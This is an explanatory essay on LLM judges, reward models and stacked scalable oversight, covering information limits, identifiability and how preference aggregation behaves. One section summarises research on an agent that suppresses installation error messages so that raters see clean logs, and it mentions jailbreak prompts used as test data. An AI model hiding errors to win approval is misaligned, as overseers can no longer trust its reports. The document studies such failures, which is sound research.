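# Stacked oversight: can a judge model recover intent that its own training never captured?

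## Judge models and the sources of their standard

A judge model is an AI model that scores, ranks or accepts the outputs of another model. Most judges are large language models, which learn to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then train them further to follow instructions. In evaluation, a judge grades a model's answers so that people do not have to read all of them. In training, developers also use the grades to update the model that produced the answers, which researchers call the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward.

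Judges are useful because many requests have no mechanical check. A computer can run a program against tests or compare a sum with the known result, but no test suite exists for a letter of condolence. In their survey *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write the general case of judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J receives n candidate outputs and returns a result R. The judge assesses a single answer when n = 1 and compares answers when n is 2 or more. The result can be a score for each candidate, a ranking, or a selection of the best.

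J prefers one candidate to another by a standard that that formula does not record. The standard lies inside J or in its instructions, and it comes from an earlier source, such as people's recorded judgments, a written rule or another model. If that source lacked part of what people wanted, J's standard may lack it too.

### The training loop

One round of training runs as follows. Developers take a prompt from a large collection, and the policy generates several answers to it. The judge scores each answer. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The next round starts from the adjusted policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, reduces the adjustment to one line:

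Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives answer a to prompt s. ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make that answer more likely. Ψ is a score for how good the answer was. The update makes the answer more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In one common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, Ψ is the answer's score minus the average score of all the answers to the same prompt, divided by the standard deviation of those scores. Suppose a judge gives four answers the scores 8, 6, 5 and 5. The average is 6, so training pushes the first answer's probability up, gives the second no push, and pushes the other two down.

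The judge affects this calculation only through Ψ. Two answers with the same score get the same weight, even if the people concerned would regard them differently, and a property that no score reflects can drift during training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a small example. Its developers trained a policy against a judge that received the final answers but not the hidden reasoning before them, and the length of that reasoning drifted. Developers often penalise the policy for moving away from a frozen copy made before this stage. This keeps the policy near its old behaviour, which helps only where that behaviour was what people wanted.

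### Reward models and human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brought this loop into wide use for language models. Lambert takes OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 as the standard recipe. Developers first train a language model on examples of questions and good answers, so that it responds to requests instead of continuing them. Then people compare several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a judge that outputs a single number. Finally, the reward model scores the policy's answers, and the loop runs until the gains level off.

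Each recorded comparison is a label such as "answer A is better than answer B". For InstructGPT, people ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 such pairs. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra component that turns its internal state into a score. Training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference in scores into the probability that one answer is preferred to the other. Because the formula uses only the difference, adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

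A preference label omits much of the rater's opinion. It records which answer the rater preferred, but not why. Lambert notes that even when raters say how much better an answer is, developers most commonly reduce the rating to a winner and a loser. Meta used the size of the preference when training the reward model for Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

### Models in place of raters

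A language model can also make the comparisons. The developer shows it a prompt and two answers, records which one it picks, and trains a reward model on the results as before. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Anthropic introduced the term with Constitutional AI, a method that gives the comparing model a set of written principles. Much of the appeal of AI feedback is its low cost. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a comparison by a leading model costs less than a cent.

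He also offers a rule of thumb that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, while model-made labels are the reverse. Noise means scattered mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many labels, and bias means a repeated mistake, which the next model learns as if it were the standard. The rule is a practitioner's generalization rather than a measurement, but it fits his observation that companies still treat human data as a serious technical advantage, even though AI feedback has become a default method in research.

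Developers can skip the reward model and prompt a language model for a verdict instead. An early and much-copied prompt, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, instructs the model to compare two answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also tells the model to ignore the answers' order and length, and to give a short explanation followed by A, B or a tie. Such judges need no special training, and their standard comes from the instructions and from everything the model learned earlier. The instruction about order does not always work. Li and colleagues describe a usual remedy: run the comparison again with the answers swapped, and record a tie if the verdict flips.

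Judges of this kind have spread very fast in evaluation. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers used a model judge before 2023, and 46% did in 2025. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% between 2020 and 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked a model judge against human evaluation. The researchers used language models to read the papers, but on a sample of 110, the models' labels for whether a paper used a model judge matched those of human annotators 95% of the time.

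Those figures cover published research, not commercial practice, and no equally clear figures exist for training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes human or AI feedback, delivered through a reward model or a prompted judge, as still the predominant method where answers can't be checked directly. The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) shows how many judges can be involved in training one model. The model's developers used rule-based checkers for logic and code, and model-based verifiers for science and mathematics. For open-ended requests, a trained judge compared each response with a fixed reference response. Another judge graded whether research reports met each criterion in a rubric fully, partly or not at all. The middle grade often conflicted with experts' preferences, so the developers converted the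 three grades into two.

### Stacks of judges

Once a model can supply labels, it can supply them to another judge. The result is a stack:

people → first judge → second judge → policy

People label outputs or write rules for the first judge. The first judge then labels a larger set of outputs, and developers train a second judge on those labels, often because the second judge is smaller and cheaper to run. The second judge then scores the policy. Each step in this chain is a level.

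Liu and colleagues built the lower part of such a stack under controlled conditions. Their first judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available parameters, which gave each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 9. They trained the second judges, smaller Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 scored examples. They then used the second judges to supply rewards for policies trained on about 117,000 other prompts. Human intent enters this stack indirectly, through whatever OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b and through a scoring prompt with rules about following instructions precisely and being helpful, accurate and harmless. The experiment also used the first judge's scores to measure success. Those scores can show how faithfully the lower levels reproduce the first judge's standard, but not what the first judge itself lacks.

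Several models can share the top position in the stack. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a group of frontier models each score a response against a rubric, and the median score on each criterion becomes the training label for a smaller judge. Taking the median discards one model's odd mistake, but a preference that most of the models share remains in the labels.

A level of oversight can also check a judge instead of teaching it. *Step 3.5 Flash* adds a second model, MetaRM, which examines the main judge's reasoning during the judge's training and lowers its reward when a correct verdict rests on faulty logic. Over 200 training steps, the judge with MetaRM did 0.5 to 3% better than the version without it on every benchmark. This is a modest gain in reasoning, and it does not show whether anyone has compared the judge's standard with what people want. *A Sovereign,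 Indic-First, Reasoning Model* compares its judge with labels from other models and states that the judge has not been validated against human preferences in Indic languages.

Besides cost, a longer-term reason for building stacks is that a policy may become better at a task than the people who check its work. Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker overseer, which may be a person, a small model or a group of imperfect evaluators, can supervise a more capable system. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) includes in its review of the field debate, in which models argue against each other before a judge, and amplification, which splits a hard question into parts that a limited judge can handle. It also includes written principles that partly replace human judgment, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker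 model's labels and ends up outperforming it. Much of this work addresses a gap in ability, but a judge can also lack information, and in that case a more able judge may do no better.

### Intent and labels

A shop might use a language model to answer customers. A customer who bought headphones three weeks ago and has opened the box asks for his money back. One answer offers an apology, a full refund and instructions for claiming it. The other offers only store credit because the box has been opened, which is all the shop's terms allow. Neither the rater nor the judge has those terms. The rater picks the first answer because it is friendly and gives the customer what he asked for, and the judge learns to score such answers highly.

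The rater was not careless, and the label accurately records which answer looked better to someone who saw only the conversation. Intent is what the people concerned want from the output, whether or not any label or rule records it. The shop wants answers that keep to its terms, and the customer presumably doesn't want a promise that the shop will refuse to honour. The label captured the wish for a clear and friendly reply but not for a true one. This omission is a bias even though the labels are human, and more labels from raters in the same position would repeat it, as would a second judge that learned from the first.

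The missing part could reach the judge by several routes. Some appear in the survey by Li and colleagues as ordinary ways to build a judge, including human labels, model-made feedback, rules and references in the prompt, and discussion among several models. For the shop, the possible sources are these:

- Labels. Raters who had the terms in front of them would choose the second answer, and a judge could learn from their choices.
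- Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. The judge's training text probably included the return terms of many shops. It may therefore mark down an unconditional promise about opened goods, though general knowledge of retail does not settle what this shop allows.
- Written rules. Someone can paste the terms into the judge's prompt.
- Reference answers or tests. A member of staff can write the correct reply for comparison, or a program can look up the order and check what the customer may claim.
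- Arguments from other models. An opposing model might point out that the first answer promises money without citing any terms. The objection is useful, but it does not contain the terms.
- New human input. The system can put the case to the shop's manager.

Amplification and additional levels of judges are ways of arranging these sources. They may get more out of what a judge can already access, but whether they can do more than that is an empirical question.

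Two shops might send identical conversations to the same raters, though one refunds opened headphones and the other gives store credit. The raters have neither shop's terms, so both shops get the same labels, and training on those labels alone produces the same judge for both, even though the right answer differs. When labels omit part of the intent, another source could supply the missing part only if it carries information about which shop this is and the judge's scores change in response. Testing the judge on fresh labels from the same raters would not show whether it has recovered that intent, because it could agree with every label and still approve the wrong refund.

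## What a judge can infer from its training data

The two shops with identical labels are a simple example of a general limit. In information theory, the mathematical study of how much one quantity reveals about another, this limit is a theorem called the data-processing inequality. The theorem assumes nothing about how a judge works, so it applies to every judge, however large.

### The data-processing inequality

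Treat intent as an unknown, V. For the shops, V has two possible values: "refund opened headphones" and "give store credit". A judge's inputs fall into four groups. They are the labels L that it learned from, its pretraining text P, the prompt C (which includes the answer to be scored and any rules) and the results T of any tools it uses. Write X for all four together. The score S depends on X, perhaps with some random variation that has nothing to do with V:

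V → X → S

The arrows mean that intent can affect the score only by affecting the inputs. Mutual information, written I(V; X), is the average amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about V. Its usual unit is the bit, and one bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. The inequality is then:

I(V; S) ≤ I(V; X)

The score S cannot carry more information about the intent V than the inputs X do, because processing the inputs cannot add information about V. If the inputs are the same whichever shop is asking, I(V; X) is zero, and so is I(V; S).

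A judge can still be right by luck, as one that always favours store credit would be for the second shop.

For a stack, the chain gets longer. Let S₁ stand for all the scores that the first judge supplies and S₂ for the scores of a second judge trained on them:

V → X → S₁ → S₂, so I(V; S₂) ≤ I(V; S₁) ≤ I(V; X)

A second judge trained only on the first one's scores therefore adds no information about V. Few real judges meet that condition. The Qwen3 judges that Liu and colleagues trained on gpt-oss-120b's scores were also pretrained, and that separate input might contain something about V that the scores left out. The inequality rules out a gain from the extra level alone, but allows one from new material introduced at that level.

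### Two intents that fit the same labels

Suppose a user has one of two intents, "prefer accurate" or "prefer short", and the judge assigns them equal probability at first. In every training pair, the more accurate answer is also the shorter one. A rater with either intent would choose the same answer, apart from mistakes that are equally likely under both intents.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of each label on the odds:

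new odds = old odds × P(label | prefer accurate) / P(label | prefer short)

On these pairs the two probabilities are equal, so each label multiplies the odds by 1. After 1,000 labels the odds are still 50:50, and more labels on these pairs would not change them.

In the next pair, the accurate answer is the longer one. The rater follows the true intent 90% of the time. If the rater picks the accurate answer, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the odds move from even to 9:1. Such a label gives about 0.53 bits about V on average, whereas the first 1,000 labels gave none. A second such label would raise the odds to 81:1 if it favored the accurate answer, or return them to even if it favored the short one.

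Pretraining could also put the judge at 90%. The judge might have learned from its training text that nine in ten people who ask this kind of question care more about accuracy than length. It would then start at odds of 9:1, and the 1,000 labels would not change them. This prior is the same for every user, including the one in ten it describes wrongly. The informative label, by contrast, came from this user and would probably have gone the other way if the user had wanted short answers.

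A judge trained to reproduce the labels may strongly favour one answer when accuracy and length conflict, even if the labels don't settle which answer is better. It might favour the shorter one because length is easier to detect. Researchers call such built-in tendencies of a learning method its inductive biases. These biases may match what the user wants, but correctly predicting 1,000 labels is no evidence that they do.

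### Reward functions that fit the same data

Training a real reward model involves far more than two candidate reward functions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which candidates even unlimited data could not rule out. A reward function is identifiable if enough data would single it out.

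Their setting is a series of steps in which a policy acts and its surroundings change. A reward function R gives each step a number, and the return is the sum of those numbers, with later steps counting for less. They treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward function into the data it would produce. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can separate R₁ from R₂. The remaining ambiguity matters only if it affects the intended use of the result, which they write as a second function, g. The source is good enough for that use if

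f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for all pairs of reward functions. "Prefer accurate" and "prefer short" fail this test, because they produce the same labels and recommend different answers.

A learner can still find the best policy despite other ambiguities. It may be unable to rule out that a constant has been added to every return, but this is as harmless as it was for a reward model's scores. Potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and an offsetting penalty for leaving it, is also harmless.

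In this analysis, pairwise comparisons determine every return up to a constant, under the generous assumptions that raters compare complete sequences and choose between them with the probabilities in the Bradley-Terry formula. This result depends on the raters making mistakes. In the formula's simplest form, a rater picks the better of two sequences 73% of the time if their returns differ by 1 and 88% of the time if they differ by 2, so the size of the gap can be inferred from the error rate. If raters never made mistakes, their choices would show only which sequence was better.

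When outcomes are uncertain, knowing how they rank is not enough to choose between actions. Suppose the worst of three outcomes is worth 0 and the best is worth 10, so an even gamble between them is worth 5 on average. A policy should take the gamble if the middle outcome is worth 1 and settle for the middle outcome if it is worth 9, but the ranking is the same in both cases.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets are finite and that people rarely choose exactly as a formula assumes. Their results are also most secure when the learned reward function is used in the environment where the data came from. If a new environment contains very different states, the reward function's values for those states depend mostly on the learning method's inductive bias. A judge in a training loop faces a similar problem because the policy keeps changing and may start to produce kinds of answers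 that nobody labelled.

Two further results apply to judges that learn from other judges or from several sources. One, a counterpart of the data-processing inequality, is that anything computed from an ambiguous object inherits its ambiguity. A second judge that learns everything from the first therefore cannot separate two reward functions that the first judge's scores leave tied. The other result is that using two data sources with different blind spots leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. But most of the sources in the study have similar blind spots within one fixed environment, so the researchers suggest collecting data from several environments. The pair with the long, accurate answer helps in the same way, because it shows the rater a situation that is missing from the other pairs.

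### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater may also lack relevant information. In the headphones case the rater didn't have the shop's terms, and a person who checks a software agent's work may see only a log of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an agent that has to install graphics drivers and CUDA, a package for computing on graphics processors. The agent can add a short instruction that discards any error messages. If the installation then fails, the rater sees a log with no errors and may prefer it to one that shows an error.

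Standard training treats such labels as correct and so rewards work that looks good to the rater. The researchers compare a policy that is best by this measure, but not truly best, with a truly best policy that does not score best by it. They prove that, if each state always produces the same observation, the first policy must make raters overestimate its work more than the second does, do worse work than the second to keep raters from underestimating it, or both.

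A learner could try to correct for this if it knew what the rater believed. Let B(h | o) be the probability that the rater gives to history h after seeing observation o, and let G(h) be that history's true return. The rater's estimate is an average:

estimate(o) = Σₕ B(h | o) · G(h)

The labels depend on G only through these averages. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages, and the rater thinks the two histories equally likely. If each history is worth 10, the rater's estimate is 10. If keeping the messages is worth −10 and discarding them is worth 30, the estimate is still 10, so every label stays the same. Even a learner that knew the rater's beliefs perfectly could adopt the second set of values and train a policy to hide errors. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for the changes to G that leave all labels unchanged.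 Unlike potential shaping, these changes can alter which policy is best, and Lang and colleagues describe the ambiguity as genuinely missing information about what the person wants.

Sometimes there is no ambiguity. Returns must be sums of the rewards of individual states, and this constraint can rule out every change that would otherwise be consistent with the labels. This happens in the paper's second example, where an agent installs a Python package and can choose to print a long log that the rater would rather not read.

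The researchers tested both examples with a simulated rater, in four settings altogether. The standard method missed the best policy in all four. A learner that used the rater's true beliefs found it in three, and the remaining ambiguity explains the failure in the fourth. The theory had also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successes, which the researchers attributed to luck. They also proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns when there is no ambiguity. This is somewhat reassuring, but the tests are very small, and nobody knows B(h | o) for a real person.

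### Modelling what the rater believed

People do not form beliefs about every detail of a computer's history. They form impressions of a few things that they care about, such as whether a program works and whether it is safe. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, build their account on such impressions. Their human belief model has four parts:

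- the features that matter to the evaluator;
- an ontology, which gives the true strength of each feature in each behaviour;
- feature beliefs, which give the strength that the evaluator thinks each feature has after a given observation;
- the valid rewards, meaning the values that the evaluator might conceivably attach to the features.

In a simplified case, an evaluator gives a program 1 point if it works and subtracts 5 if it has a security vulnerability. The learner does not know these values. The first program works but has a vulnerability that the evaluator misses, so the evaluator rates it 1. A learner that took this rating at face value would conclude that vulnerabilities do no harm, while a learner with the belief model would conclude nothing about vulnerabilities, because the evaluator did not think there was one.

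The evaluator then rates a second working program, notices a vulnerability in it and gives it −4. The learner can subtract this from the first program's rating of 1 and find that a vulnerability lowers a rating by 5 points. It can then correct the first program's rating to −4. The learner could infer the same penalty if the second program were actually safe, as long as it knew that the evaluator had thought the program vulnerable.

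A judge trained this way could improve on the labels it learned from. The data-processing inequality still holds, because the belief model is an additional input. Someone or something has to supply the information that the first program is vulnerable and that the evaluator overlooked the vulnerability.

Let w be the list of values, b(o) the features that the evaluator believes are present after observation o, and a(x) the true features of behaviour x. The rating is w · b(o) and the true worth is w · a(x), where the dot means multiplying each value by the strength of its feature and adding up the results. Suppose there are enough ratings to fix w · b(o) for every observation. Changing the values by some amount d leaves every rating the same if d · b(o) = 0 for every o. The belief model is complete if every such change that the valid rewards permit also has d · a(x) = 0 for every x. Any uncertainty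 that the ratings leave about the evaluator's values then makes no difference to the true worth of any behaviour. With only the first program, the belief model is incomplete, because the value of a vulnerability could change without affecting any rating. Adding the second program makes it complete.

Exact knowledge of an evaluator's beliefs is hard to obtain, so Lang and Forré propose a weaker requirement called belief model covering. The learner may use a different and richer model of the evaluator, as long as a single set of values within it can reproduce both the evaluator's ratings and the true worth of the behaviour. If this richer model is complete, the ratings still determine the true worth. As a preliminary proposal, they suggest adapting a foundation model (a large pretrained model) so that its internal representations mimic what the evaluator believes. The learner would fit the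 values to those representations and then apply them to representations of what really happened. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* pursues a related idea by adjusting the Bradley-Terry formula to allow for what annotators know and how well they judge.

Covering does not help if the richer model is itself incomplete. The learner then needs more information about V, either from the evaluator's ratings of more varied observations or from a further constraint on the values. The constraint might be, for example, that a vulnerability matters to this evaluator exactly as much as another fault whose importance the learner can infer from the ratings.

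### Information and usable information

A judge can also fail to use information that it already has. Suppose the shop's terms are in the prompt after all. Page 2 classes headphones as hygiene goods, and page 9 says that opened hygiene goods qualify only for store credit. A small judge that has to score the answers immediately might do no better than chance. Given the same prompt, it might be right nine times in ten if it first copies out the relevant clauses and combines them.

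Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a measure for this difference. Let F be the family of predictors that an observer is able to run. (They write it as a script V, but V already stands for intent here.) A predictor assigns probabilities to the possible values of V, and its surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the true one. H_F(V | X) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in F achieves when it sees X, and H_F(V) is the lowest without X. Usable information is the improvement:

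I_F(X → V) = H_F(V) − H_F(V | X)

If F contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. For the small judge, the shop's terms as first presented hold no usable information about which answer is right. After the judge copies out and combines the clauses, the combined text holds about 0.53 bits, assuming the judge is then right nine times in ten and states 90% confidence. The one informative label provided the same amount, but here the judge received nothing new from outside.

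Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so the encrypted text has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text has. A reader who can't decrypt it learns almost nothing from it, so decryption raises the usable information from near zero. They present this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, disagrees, arguing that processing only makes existing information more usable. The second description is more exact, because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and remains true. Usable information is a different quantity that does not have to obey it.

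The effect can be very large. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess using the rules and its own training procedure, without any human games. The rules are short, but the trained model takes up megabytes. In one sense the rules already determined everything AlphaZero found, but no player could have seen it just by reading them.

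Computation does not always yield something worth learning, though. Finzi and colleagues took three simple rules for updating a row of 64 black or white cells, applied each rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the result. With one rule, the models soon learned all there was to learn. With another, they made no progress because the output was effectively random to them. They kept improving with further training only on the third. The three programs were nearly the same length and used the same amount of computation. The researchers' measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and they stress that this structure may be irrelevant to a given task.

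Chess is also an unusually favourable case. Its rules define who has won, so enough search will reveal which moves are good. A judge cannot work out a shop's refund policy from a customer's message in this way, however long it reasons. Xu and colleagues prove a corresponding result for their measure, usable information, which is zero for every family of predictors if X and V are independent. The 1,000 labels on pairs where accuracy and brevity coincide are independent of the user's choice between the two, so reasoning about those labels will not help the judge infer that choice.

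An oversight method may appear to work because the judge makes better use of its inputs, or because it has information that nobody accounted for. *Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight* (2026) reanalyzes earlier work in which simple oversight procedures had seemed to succeed. It finds that the human evaluators knew things the models did not, and that this knowledge probably contributed to the good results. The paper predicts that this advantage will shrink as models become more capable.

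## How preference training produces an average, and how the next judge inherits it

A judge can also lack information that its raters had. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but does not reach the model trained on it. A rater's income, mood or reading of the instructions can all be hidden context. Developers usually pool labels from many people without telling the model who made each one, so the judge must fit one score per answer to choices that followed different standards. The fitted score averages over those standards, but it is not the average of how much the raters value the answer.

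### The Bradley-Terry formula with more than one kind of rater

The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b:

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Here u(a) and u(b) are the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of ln 4, about 1.39, gives 80%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. So if a wins 80% of its comparisons with b and there are no other answers, the best-fitting gap is ln 4.

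The formula was designed for raters who share one set of values and sometimes make mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues replace u(a) with u(a, z), the value of answer a to a rater in hidden context z. In their model each rater always picks the answer worth more to him or her, so the labels on a pair vary only because z varies. They then ask which scores a judge would learn from unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, if it could give every answer any score it liked. They prove that these scores rank the answers by Borda count, a quantity from an 18th-century voting rule:

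BC(a) = the average, over the alternatives b, of P(a over b)

The Borda count of an answer a is the probability that a random rater prefers a to a random alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count. When the scores match the data best, no small change to a's score can improve the fit. This happens only when the average win rate that the formula predicts for a equals the one in the data, which is a's Borda count. The predicted average always rises with the score, so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

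### The Pell Grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful, including whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers (the researchers suggest 80%) come from high-income families and would rather read something else. The researchers do not assign numbers to the information's value, so the values below are only illustrative.

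| | Value to high-income raters (80%) | Value to low-income raters (20%) | Mean value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other content | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Grant information | 0 | 10 | 2 | 20% |

The judge learns to score other content 1.39 points above grant information, although grant information has the higher mean value (2 versus 0.8). A policy trained on these scores will learn to leave out grant information.

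The labels do not record how strongly anyone felt. If the grant information were worth 2 to low-income students instead of 10, its mean value would be 0.4 and other content would be better on average, but every label would stay the same. The pooled labels also do not record who preferred what. Identical students who each pick other content four times out of five would produce the same 80:20 split, with no minority whose needs the chatbot was ignoring.

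Raters' mistakes help less here than they did with a single rater, whose error rate showed the size of the gap between two options. Suppose each student chooses with Bradley-Terry probabilities. High-income students then pick other content 73% of the time and low-income students almost never do, so other content wins about 58% of comparisons. If the grant information were worth 3 to low-income students instead of 10, other content would win 59%. Grant information is better on average when it is worth 10 to them and worse when it is worth 3, but the results differ by only one percentage point. The Bradley-Terry curve is nearly flat for people with strong preferences, so their labels hardly change as the preference gets stronger.

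More data of this kind would not settle the matter in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by mean value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited samples. Halpern and colleagues describe the same identifiability failure for raters who make Bradley-Terry errors, because two populations can have the same win rates but different mean values.

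### The other answers affect the score

Because a Borda count is an average over alternatives, an answer's rank can depend on which other answers are in the training data. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%. The judge therefore gives B the highest score, even though most raters prefer A to B and A would score higher than B if C were not in the data.

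Halpern and colleagues review work showing that near-duplicate answers can change a Bradley-Terry judge's scores for other answers. Language models make this more likely because they tend to produce many versions of the same answer. One fix gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. It needs no new labels, but someone has to decide how to measure similarity.

A real judge cannot score each answer independently, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. This constraint can do more damage than the voting rule itself. The survey describes a proof that when a judge computes a weighted sum of fixed features, there are some populations in which every rater prefers one answer and the trained judge still scores the other higher. The training method has to fit all the comparisons at once, so it may rank a unanimous pair wrongly to fit other comparisons that count for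 more. The proof does not show how often this happens.

### What the second judge receives

Suppose the college company uses its judge to label a million new pairs and trains a cheaper judge on them. What the second judge learns depends on how the first one turns scores into labels.

If the first judge labels each pair with the option it is more likely to choose, other content beats grant information 100:0 in the new data. Someone who looked only at these labels would conclude that nobody wanted the grant information. No finite score gap fits a 100:0 record exactly, so training keeps widening the gap until something, such as a penalty on large scores, stops it.

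The first judge could instead sample each label from its own probabilities. The second judge would then receive labels split 80:20 and learn the same gap of 1.39. This preserves the amount of disagreement, but the 20% of labels that favour grant information are now scattered at random, with no connection to low-income students, because the first judge could not identify those students. A third judge trained in the same way would learn the same split.

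Sampling is also less faithful to the raters with answers A, B and C above than in the two-answer case. Although 60% of raters preferred A to B, the first judge scores B higher. If it labels pairs with its likelier choice, the second judge learns that B always beats A. If it samples, B still beats A in about 58% of the new labels. The first judge gives each answer one score, and no set of three scores reproduces all three win rates, so sampling passes on only an approximation of the raters' preferences.

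Developers often remove disagreement before training any judge. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects take a majority vote among the raters of each pair and treat the minority labels as noise. The fitted scores then follow a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. In the example, A would win both of its contests and come first. The majority vote, which many engineers would regard as data cleaning, would thus determine whether the policy's target is A or B.

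A judge's input can reveal some of the context that would otherwise be hidden. For example, a student who mentions a fee waiver gives a clue about family income. If low-income raters labelled conversations with similar clues, the first judge could learn to score grant information higher in such conversations and pass that preference on to the second judge. If a student gives no such clue, neither judge can infer the family's income.

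### Evidence from real labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public Anthropic dataset, in which the hidden context is known, to test the effect of pooling. Raters chose the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on the combined data, without labels showing which instruction the raters had followed. They then gave each model pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often it scored the harmful response higher.

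The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher 52.4% of the time and the harmlessness model 3.7%, with the combined model in between at 25.1%. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, the combined model agreed with raters 68.2% of the time, against 72.6% for the helpfulness model and 49.5%, about chance, for the harmlessness model. Each group of raters had followed its instruction, but the combined scores matched both instructions less well than the specialised models did. The test did not train a chatbot on the scores, so it measures how the judge scores responses rather than how a trained policy behaves.

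Disagreement among people who all follow the same instruction is harder to study, because most datasets have few ratings per answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) chose 50 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. For each request, 25 people rated each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs, for 31,250 labels in all. People often disagreed about which response was better. The researchers compared the average human ratings with scores from six highly ranked reward models, four prompted judges and 56 language models. Each language model's score was how predictable the response was under that model.

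For all three kinds of scorer, agreement with the human average was lower on responses of similar quality and on responses that divided the raters. Some of this drop is expected from the statistics alone, because when the human averages in a subset are close together, small errors in them or in the judge's scores disturb the ordering more and lower the correlation. The result held under other ways of choosing the subsets, but many such choices would also narrow the range of human averages, so it doesn't prove that judges have a special difficulty with disagreement. It does show that a judge's score is a poor guide even to the average opinion when the answers are close.

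Jiang and colleagues point out that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally well on average, so training pushes a policy towards one of them for no good reason. Group Relative Policy Optimization could make this worse, because it divides by the spread of the scores. If four answers are equally good and the judge's scores differ only slightly, the division enlarges those differences until they affect the policy as much as real differences in quality would.

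### How much value the average can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how bad the outcome can get for users on average. In their model, each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1, and chooses between two answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to β times the difference in value. A higher β means more decisive users. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. A training method's distortion is the best achievable mean value divided by the mean value the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is highest, so a perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

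With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. This is about 2.5 at β = 5 and about 5 at β = 10, however many users take part. The proof uses a population in which a small minority values one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the majority gives the special answer 0 and every other answer a tiny positive value. With the right group sizes, every pair splits 50:50. The special answer is far better on average, and the labels contain no sign of it.

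The Pell Grant example fits this setting if we divide its values by 10, which puts them between 0 and 1. The version with Bradley-Terry errors then has β = 10. Choosing other content yields 0.8 when 2 was possible, which is worse by a factor of 2.5.

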